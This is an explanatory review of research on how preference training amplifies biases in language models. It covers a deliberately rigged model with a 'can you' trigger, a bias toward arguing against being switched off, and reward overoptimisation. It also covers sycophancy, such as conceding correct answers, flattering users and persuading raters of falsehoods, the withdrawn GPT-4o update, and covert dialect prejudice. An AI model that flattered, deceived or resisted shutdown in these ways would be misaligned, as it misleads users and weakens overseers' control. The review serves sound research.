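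Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers suggest a single average penalty instead. A harder problem is that the developer must know which beliefs are false and have a way to detect agreement. Most conversations, unlike quiz questions, have no answer key. A language model in training could also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, for example by mentioning only the evidence on the user's side. Even if all this works, the correction only stops sycophancy from growing and doesn't remove any that the starting model already had.

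### A model whose better answers were biased

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme case of a trait that accompanies quality. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answers, about equally often, whenever a prompt contained "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning AI, and the other was poor or harmful and didn't mention it.

They then ran standard RLHF. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them, and the best and worst answers formed a preference pair. In 41% of the pairs only the chosen answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Twenty human annotators who judged answers to 1,000 prompts produced a similar pattern (36% and 1%).

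When GPT-4.1 compared two versions of an answer with similar content, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings chose the version with "AI" 77% of the time. The labels showed which answer won but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the word as well as quality.

Before RLHF, 19.4% of the model's answers mentioned AI. After training with PPO or DPO, all of them did. Only about a fifth of the prompts in the dataset contained "can you", so the behaviour must have spread well beyond the prompts that triggered it. Best-of-16 raised the rate from 20% to 60%. The researchers repeated the best-of-N test with nine more harmful biases, and all nine grew. These included sexism, praise for Tesla and arguments against being switched off.

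The controls support the idea that the link between bias and quality drives the effect. Best-of-16 raised the rate of biased answers from 11% to 33% when they were only slightly better than the others, but didn't raise it when the two kinds were about equally good.

Replacing the reward model with an unbiased one didn't stop the bias from growing. Four public reward models, among them the Llama-based Skywork model, mostly gave higher scores to answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Selecting among the rigged model's answers with these reward models still raised the bias rate, because the answers that mentioned AI were better. As the covariance theorem predicts, a reward model can penalise a trait and still cause it to spread if the trait accompanies something that the model rewards more.

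Two further experiments come closer to ordinary training. In one, the researchers mixed biased pairs into a standard dataset. When biased pairs made up 5% of the data, the bias grew under best-of-N about as much as it had with the original dataset. At that rate, a developer who buys a million pairs would have trouble noticing the pattern in 50,000 of them.

In the other, they trained reward models on the biased pairs and used them to train two clean models with no built-in link. The share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% with Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% with Llama-3.2-3B, which raised the odds by factors of about 2.5 and 1.4. Both higher figures come from the point in training where the answers were best. These effects are much smaller than the jump to 100%, but they are probably a better guide to what biased labels do to a model with no such link.

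### Repairs that cost quality

Hahm and colleagues tried four repairs on the rigged model, three of which change how the reward model learns. The table gives the highest bias rate under PPO with each repair, and how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Reward model | Method | Bias rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | Discards information that doesn't help to predict the preference | 59% | 64% |
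| RRM | Adds pairs in which the losing answer belongs to a different prompt | 67% | 70% |
| WARM | Averages the weights of several reward models | 100% | over 90% |

InfoRM and RRM kept the bias lower but also eliminated most of the improvement in quality. Averaging several reward models helps when each makes different mistakes, but here all were trained on the same skewed preference pairs.

The fourth repair was to collect new preferences on the trained model's answers and start again, as developers do when they buy labels in rounds. The first three rounds did not change how fast the bias grew. Growth had slowed considerably by the fifth, but a developer would have to pay for several rounds of labels before seeing this benefit. By then both answers in a pair usually mentioned AI (65% of pairs, up from 3%), so the word no longer distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. Quality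 also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

The set-up makes this trade-off harsher than it would be for an ordinary model. The rigged model was trained to write good answers only with the keyword, so a repair that discourages the word mostly pushes the model towards poor answers. An ordinary model can write good answers without the keyword, and a repair that finds them would reduce quality less, though the experiment can't show how much less.

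Labels that include reasons would address the cause more directly. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without experiments, Cheng (2026) argues for asking annotators what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. Such a label could count against a keyword even when annotators would prefer the answer that contains it. Annotators would still have to notice the problem, and a mild political slant is harder to notice than a word repeated in every sentence.

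Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether links this strong arise unless someone builds them deliberately. Weak links do, such as the one between length and information. Hahm and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reward models trained to recognise truthful statements turned out to have a political slant. No commercial model has been shown to have acquired a specific, unwanted opinion in this way.

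### When the true score starts to fall

Amplification can happen even when the reward model accurately predicts what people prefer. Overoptimisation is a related problem caused by errors in the reward model's predictions. As training continues, the reward model's scores keep rising, while the answers improve at first and then get worse.

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole curve would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

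With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed two formulas:

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and the starting model has a score of zero. In the first formula, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

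Larger reward models and more labels raised gold scores and made them decline less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance, and training on the same data four times didn't help. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more.

At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty did no more than stopping training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a larger β limits how far a model moves but does not improve the direction in which it moves.

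Random error in the scores isn't enough to explain the decline. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the score is then a real gain in quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall. Something else must cause the decline, such as errors that grow as answers become less like those in the training pairs.

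Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Adding a length correction to the objective didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. A strong KL penalty may therefore limit the total change in a model but make padding a larger share of that change.

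The obvious remedy, stopping training when quality peaks, guards against errors that make answers worse overall, but later results show that it doesn't protect against a bias that comes with better answers. In experiments by Hahm and colleagues, quality and bias rose together. Under DPO and best-of-N, the checkpoints or values of N with the higher win rate always had the higher bias rate too. A developer who watched only for a drop in quality would have picked the most biased version as the best one.

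### When optimisation reduces a bias

The odds formula also applies when annotators prefer answers without a trait. If they prefer them 60:40, optimising with β = 0.2 divides the odds of the trait by 7.6. A trait found in 20% of starting answers falls to 3%, and one found in 80% falls to about 35%.

In both 2026 experiments, optimisation sometimes reduced the bias. On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward favoured correcting the user's mistake, so best-of-N made agreeing with it less common. Hahm and colleagues ran best-of-N on their two clean models with a public reward model that mostly preferred answers without the word "AI". As N rose from 4 to 16, the share of answers with the word fell from 15.6% to 13.4% for one model and from 17.6% to 14.8% for the other.

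Whether training makes a trait more or less common therefore depends on the prompt as well as the trait, and averaging across prompts can hide this. If training makes a model less sycophantic about arithmetic and more sycophantic about health, a single sycophancy score might not change. Developers can check the direction before training by sampling answers with and without the trait on each kind of prompt and comparing the average of exp(r/β) in the two groups. The answers should come from the model being trained, because even a reward model that doesn't favour the trait can make it more common if that model's better answers happen to have it.

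## Biases that grow in real models after preference training

The odds formula allows a bias to grow, shrink or stay the same, so researchers have to measure what happened in a particular model. The best comparison tests one model immediately before and after preference training, but few developers publish both versions. Researchers have often instead tested only the finished assistant, or compared it with the base model, which also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning in the result. This weakens much of the evidence on four tendencies often blamed on preference training: agreeing with users, persuading raters of false claims, advising against action in moral dilemmas, and giving everyone much the same answer.

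### Five sycophantic assistants in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the largest Llama 2 chat model. All five were sycophantic to some degree in four tests:

- The assistant commented on a poem, an argument or a mathematics solution. It was more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user disliked it.
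- After the assistant had answered a question, the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- The user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer. This cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the least.
- The user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. Assistants that could name the right poet when asked often repeated the mistake, for instance by discussing John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath.

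These tests don't show when the assistants became sycophantic, so the researchers looked for a cause in the training. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the annotators' choices on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

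The researchers then used the reward model from Claude 2's training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer less likely to follow a wrong suggestion or repeat a wrong attribution. But the same reward model picked less sycophantic answers when the researchers put a request for truthfulness before the conversation, so without that request it had missed better answers.

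Only one of their experiments tracked a model during preference training. Biased feedback and repeated misattributions both became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Misattributions had become less common with best-of-N, which used the same reward model. The starting models and prompts differed, and the covariance theorem suggests this could be enough to reverse the effect. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages must have contributed.

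### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model followed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

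OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

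OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the new model's sycophancy. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the model. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

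Both models in this comparison had been through preference training, so it can't show what such training does in general. It suggests that the choice of reward signals matters a lot, since OpenAI says one signal restrained sycophancy and another encouraged it. The thumbs-up data is a plausible cause, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

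Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be especially likely to reward agreement, because the person rating an answer is the one whose opinion it has just praised or corrected. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that agreement would earn more reward in this situation. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with their conjecture but doesn't test it.

### How much do people reward agreement?

Many measurements of sycophancy don't distinguish agreeing with a user who is right, which isn't a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), separated the two cases in three sets of human choices. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In a check on 299 answers, its judgment of whether the agreement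 was inappropriate matched that of most human judges 92% of the time.

The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
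| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People in HH-RLHF rewarded agreement mostly when it was deserved, LMArena's voters rewarded it most when it was undeserved, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that pushed back against invalid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the annotators' role explains part of the difference, because a visitor to a voting site may pick whatever pleases them, while an annotator in a study of values may judge more carefully. The conversations also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the annotators' role.

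They describe the overall preference for agreement as weak, but optimisation can greatly amplify it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer was preferred about 59% of the time. If a reward model learned this as a fixed reward gap, the optimal policy with β = 0.2 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about six.

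### Following three open models through training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked whether anything like that happens in practice. They used three families of small models whose developers had published a version after each training stage: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The developers had trained OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 with DPO, and SmolLM3 with a closely related method called APO.

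Three tests measured sycophancy, with a higher score always meaning more of it. The first measured how often a model gave up a correct answer about mathematics or medicine as the user raised increasingly elaborate objections. In the second, the user described their background and opinions and asked which of two positions the model supported, so an unbiased model should agree with the user about half the time. The third used requests for personal advice, many from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It counted answers that offered emotional validation, avoided direct guidance or accepted a questionable premise.

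| Test | Model | Base model (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After preference training (%) | Final model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Giving up a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Giving up a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sharing the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
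| Sharing the user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Sharing the user's opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised four of the nine scores, lowered four and left one unchanged. The average change was about +0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect on personal advice, raising those scores by 27 to 35 points.

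Some biases did grow in individual models, though the averages hide this. All three of OLMo 3's scores rose during preference training. Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, which roughly doubles the odds of agreement. That was the largest change in odds from preference training in the table, but it is still well below a factor of six.

The biggest late increase came from a different source, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. During this last stage of training, OLMo 3's agreement with people's opinions rose by 11.7 points. The scores alone don't show why rewarding checkable results would make a model agree more with people's politics or philosophy, and the reason isn't obvious.

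To find out which data were responsible, Yang and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's internal numbers for answers that agreed with the user and for answers that didn't. This gave them a direction, like the one Fein and colleagues found for hedging in reward models. They then scored samples of the training data by how far they lay along it. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and from preference training scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each model family also came from supervised fine-tuning.

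The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker than the test scores. The highest-scoring texts were full of words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a cheerful tone. Pushing OLMo 3 along the direction hardly changed its sycophancy, although it roughly doubled the scores of the other two models. The number of examples is also a poor measure of their influence, because preference training works through the contrast between two answers. In all three families, the chosen answers lay further in the sycophantic direction than the rejected ones.

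The most serious complication is that many of the examples used for supervised fine-tuning were written by frontier models that had already been through preference training. A small open model could therefore pick up their manner by imitation, before its own preference training begins. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but can't trace it because the makers of frontier models don't publish their training data.

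Their results show that preference training isn't the main stage at which sycophancy appears in these three families, but they can't rule out human preferences as a more distant cause. The models are also small, and Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which sycophancy tended to increase with size.

It is hard to say whether assistants have improved since 2023, partly because the answer depends on the test. In the open models, training as a whole made it less common to give up a correct answer, but it increased agreement with opinions and validation in personal advice. Yang and colleagues also measured only one release per family and used different questions from those of 2023, so the two sets of numbers don't form a trend.

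Some sycophancy also arises after training has ended. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite agreement. Placing the user's own profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A past conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person wasn't the user, whereas a long analytical text lowered it slightly. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. An assistant may therefore agree with a user more and more because of a stored profile, without any change in the model's weights.

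### Wrong answers that convince raters

Raters choose the answers that seem right to them, so preference training can reward a wrong answer that agrees with the user or is argued well.

Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they had a Claude model write 4,096 answers supporting the mistaken user and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored these answers above a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the false answers, since each was the best of thousands and the plain corrections gave no explanation. When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher than the false answer. But for the hardest misconceptions, the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

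People had similar trouble. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each false answer with a correction that gave reasons. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers didn't hold the false beliefs themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes; they couldn't tell which argument was right. Letting them look things up might well have helped, as it did for the annotators who checked pairs for Skywork.

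To test how such errors affect which answer is selected, the researchers again generated 4,096 answers per misconception from a Claude model instructed to agree with the user. A perfect judge, which always picked a truthful answer if there was one, had to pick a sycophantic answer for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model picked one for about 75%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, at least one answer corrected the user, but the reward model picked a sycophantic one.

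In these experiments the researchers asked for persuasive falsehoods. Wen and colleagues (2024) reported that training could make a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch even without such a request. Testing this kind of claim requires a comparison with the same model just before preference training, because supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model to write fluently and confidently. The evaluators also need an independent way to establish the right answer. If they measure only approval, they can't tell whether a model has become more accurate or more convincing. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update had much the same weakness.

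### Inaction and the answer "no"

Raters are even less likely to notice a bias that shows up only when somebody asks the same question in two ways. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. That person could ask whether to leave the call to help, or whether to stay on the call instead of helping. Answering "no" to both questions gives contradictory advice, though either answer might look reasonable on its own.

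In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for such patterns in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. Their first study compared the models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some concerned rules and consequences, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. Others, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

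People often judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing, according to 404 Media.

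Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" meant acting in one version and not acting in the other. This separated a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Most of the models leaned towards "no" whether it meant acting or not acting. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

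The fourth study looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version showed both biases strongly. The base model showed neither, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. As a control, Centaur shows that further training doesn't produce these biases by itself, so the content of the training must matter.

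Maier blames the attempt to match what a company and its users consider good behaviour in a chatbot. That may be right, but the comparison covers all the training between the base model and the finished assistant. Example answers written for supervised fine-tuning could have taught the same caution. So could training to refuse dangerous requests, if the model generalised from refusing help to answering "no" in general. This would be fairly easy to test, because Tülu 3 starts from the same Llama 3.1 base model and its developers released the intermediate versions. Running the dilemmas on each version would show at which stage the two biases appear.

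The base model's clean result also calls for caution, because a model that answered yes or no almost at random would show no bias either. Models' moral judgements are also sensitive to presentation. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers, and they concluded that earlier findings in the field didn't hold up. Cheung and colleagues deliberately varied the wording, so their main result is less exposed to this problem. Still, the exact percentages probably depend on the format, and the four models date from 2023 and 2024.

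Ordinary preference labels would have little chance of correcting these biases, because an annotator compares two answers to one wording of a dilemma and never sees what the model would have advised under the other wording. Maier recommends using methods from psychology to test whether models are consistent, instead of relying on how much people like their advice. He also mentions a study in which people rated advice from language models as slightly more moral and trustworthy than an expert ethicist's.

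### The same answer for everyone

A bias towards sameness is invisible in a single answer for a similar reason. Each reader who asks for a metaphor about time may like one that compares it to a river, and the problem only appears when thousands of readers get the same comparison.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made this a prominent concern. It argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, both across repeated answers from one model and across different models, and that this threatens human creativity in the long run. In its best-known example, answers to the request "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fell into just two groups.

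Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example with several methods, including labeling what each answer compared time to, and found that the answers didn't form two groups. They also objected that *Artificial Hivemind* used the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, even if two very original people wrote them. This choice of baseline accounted for much of the reported sameness, but not all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the larger claim is true.

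We can't tell from the similarity between finished models which stage of training produced it. Models may sound alike because they learned from the same web pages or from each other's output. Some habits can also come from specific documents. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used after its base training.

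The same paper cites better evidence on the effect of preference training within one model. In an analysis by Liu, supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of answers and DPO reduced it. After alignment, repeated answers to 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA all meant the same thing. That isn't necessarily bad, because TruthfulQA asks about facts, and a model that can answer correctly should do so every time. A drop in variety is more worrying for stories, jokes or gift ideas. However, in the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning could also make a model's answers more or less varied than the target, depending on the model and the data.

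Optimisation alone causes some loss of variety, since a small β turns mild preferences into strong ones. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) also points to the raters, who tend to prefer familiar text (answers to which a base model already gives a high probability) even when another answer is equally correct. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because even a perfect reward model would reproduce this preference.

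Raters' slight preference for familiar answers can have a large effect because it favours answers that were already common. Suppose a model tells an old joke three times as often as a new one that is just as funny, and raters choose the old joke 53% of the time. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the old joke's odds by about 3.3, and the model then tells it about ten times as often as the new one.

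The repair is to change the prompt. A user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five, with the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for collecting training data as well. This might work because the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while the most typical reply to a request for five is a list of different ones. The probabilities a model writes down don't necessarily match how often it would give each answer, but the user may need only a rough spread.

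*Artificial Hivemind* concluded that changing how a model is used is not enough and that developers would have to change the training. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this too, because prompting reliably made the answers more varied in their tests. The Community Alignment researchers got a similar result when they asked one model for four answers with diverse values. So preference training may make unusual answers rare without making the model unable to write them.

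*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several options for developers who want to change the training. They can fine-tune on many valid answers to the same prompt, favour good but rare answers when they build preference pairs, or add a reward for novelty. Unusual answers are often unusual because they are bad, so each option risks going too far.

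## Social prejudice that remains after alignment training

Feedback training hardly changed InstructGPT's scores on two tests of social bias, but later models do much better on such tests. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 questions that it could answer only by guessing from a stereotype. In 98% of cases, it correctly replied that it didn't have enough information.

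These questions test for overt prejudice, which is prejudice in what a model writes about a group named in the prompt. Covert prejudice is a difference in how a model treats people when the prompt only implies their group, for example through dialect. A model can write nothing bad about African Americans and still suggest a worse job for someone who writes in African American English.

Some overt prejudice also remains. Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, asked 12 models to judge scenarios from four datasets of social bias. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly called 3% of the biased scenarios unbiased, compared with 12% for GPT-4o and 33% for Llama 3.1 8B. Further training seems to reduce open hostility. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such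 as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured the group called "we" and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the models with further training did.

### Why annotators can't see the difference

An annotator who sees an insult in one answer can choose the other. But covert prejudice, like the bias towards answering "no", only appears when someone compares answers to two different prompts.

Suppose a model screens two application letters with the same content and recommends an interview 70% of the time for the one in standard English and 60% for the one in African American English.

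Even perfectly fair annotators would leave this prejudice in place. Suppose they favour an interview equally strongly for both letters, and training doubles the odds of an interview in each case. The first applicant's odds rise from 2.33 to 4.67 (an 82% chance), and the second's from 1.5 to 3 (a 75% chance). The first applicant's odds are still 1.56 times the second's. In the ideal solution to the training objective, this ratio changes only if the reward model treats the two letters differently, so one should expect the prejudice to persist with ordinary preference labels.

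### The same message in two dialects

The best-known evidence of covert prejudice comes from models that are several years old. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard English, without ever mentioning race.

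One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations, such as "I be so happy" with "I am so happy". A second set used unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which is more realistic but lets differences in subject affect the result. The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". Both sets gave broadly similar results, so the published averages combine them.

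The models linked African American English to adjectives more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in a series of American surveys going back to 1933. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5's strongest associations with the dialect were all negative, even though their strongest associations were all positive when the prompt named African Americans openly.

Hofmann and colleagues then asked for judgements about the writers:

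- **Jobs.** The models linked standard English with occupations such as professor, psychologist and economist, and African American English with cook, soldier and guard. The more closely a model linked an occupation with African American English, the less prestigious the occupation tended to be.
- **Convictions.** In an imaginary trial with the tweet as the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English.
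- **Death sentences.** When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

These gaps correspond to about 34% higher odds of conviction and 30% higher odds of a death sentence. Because courts don't decide cases from a single tweet, the gaps don't measure how often a model would harm a real defendant. But further tests with Appalachian English and with texts containing random errors indicate that a general bias against non-standard writing doesn't adequately explain them.

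Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to see what feedback training had changed. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For the covert stereotypes it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. The covert stereotypes therefore persisted, although the test used only nine prompts per model and could have missed a modest change. OpenAI may also have made other changes between the two models.

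In the direct comparison, models trained with human feedback showed slightly stronger covert stereotypes, but the increase was not statistically significant. It therefore doesn't support the description of these models in the paper's discussion as having stronger covert prejudice. There is better evidence that using a larger model doesn't solve the problem. Larger models processed African American English more accurately and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice.

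### Word associations in models that pass the usual tests

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure associations that people may not admit to. People sort words into categories, and the test records how much faster they are when, say, negative words share a category with a marginalised group. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues instead gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two names or group labels after each.

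In one example, GPT-4 assigned 14 school subjects to "boy" or "girl". Five of the seven subjects it gave to girls were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it gave to boys were in science or mathematics. The bias score adds these two shares and subtracts one:

bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no association, 1 means every word follows the stereotype, and −1 means every word goes against it. In another example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", which gives a score of 1.

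In a second test, the model had to decide between two people. It wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Other prompts presented a Black and a White candidate for jobs as a secretary and an executive. The researchers used comparisons because psychologists have found that comparing two candidates reveals more implicit bias than judging each one separately.

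The study tested eight chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family with 33,600 prompts on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each test. Race produced the largest effects. A few results ran opposite to the stereotype, such as a preference for gay candidates.

Bai and colleagues report the overall effects as t-values (76.4 for associations and 36.3 for decisions). Because t-values grow with the number of prompts, dividing them by the square root of that number gives a better measure of effect size. By this measure, the association scores averaged about 0.4 standard deviations above zero. If each decision counts as one yes-or-no outcome, about 61% went against the marginalised group, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. The models refused to answer in about 20% of the decision tests but never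 in the association tests.

These results show that prejudice was present after alignment training, but not whether training had increased it. Bai and colleagues suggest that RLHF may amplify bias in relative decisions because annotators also make relative choices. They didn't compare the models before and after alignment training, so this remains a guess.

### A bias that grew with alignment

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B. Overt prompts had the model state how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". Covert prompts had it assign "black" and "white" to words such as "revolver" and "wallet". The 9,232 prompts were closely matched in wording and length.

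Alignment training cut agreement with the openly biased statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in the covert prompts, the share of answers that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, increasing the odds of a biased answer about sixfold. An unbiased model would score 50%. The comparison covers all the training between the two versions, so we can't tell whether preference labels were responsible.

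The result is weaker evidence of how the model treats people than it first seems, because the aligned model apparently treated "black" and "white" as colours unless something in the prompt pointed to race. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time, so it leaned slightly the other way. When the prompts stated that "black" and "white" were colours, it gave biased answers 93.6% of the time, almost the same as when they gave no explanation.

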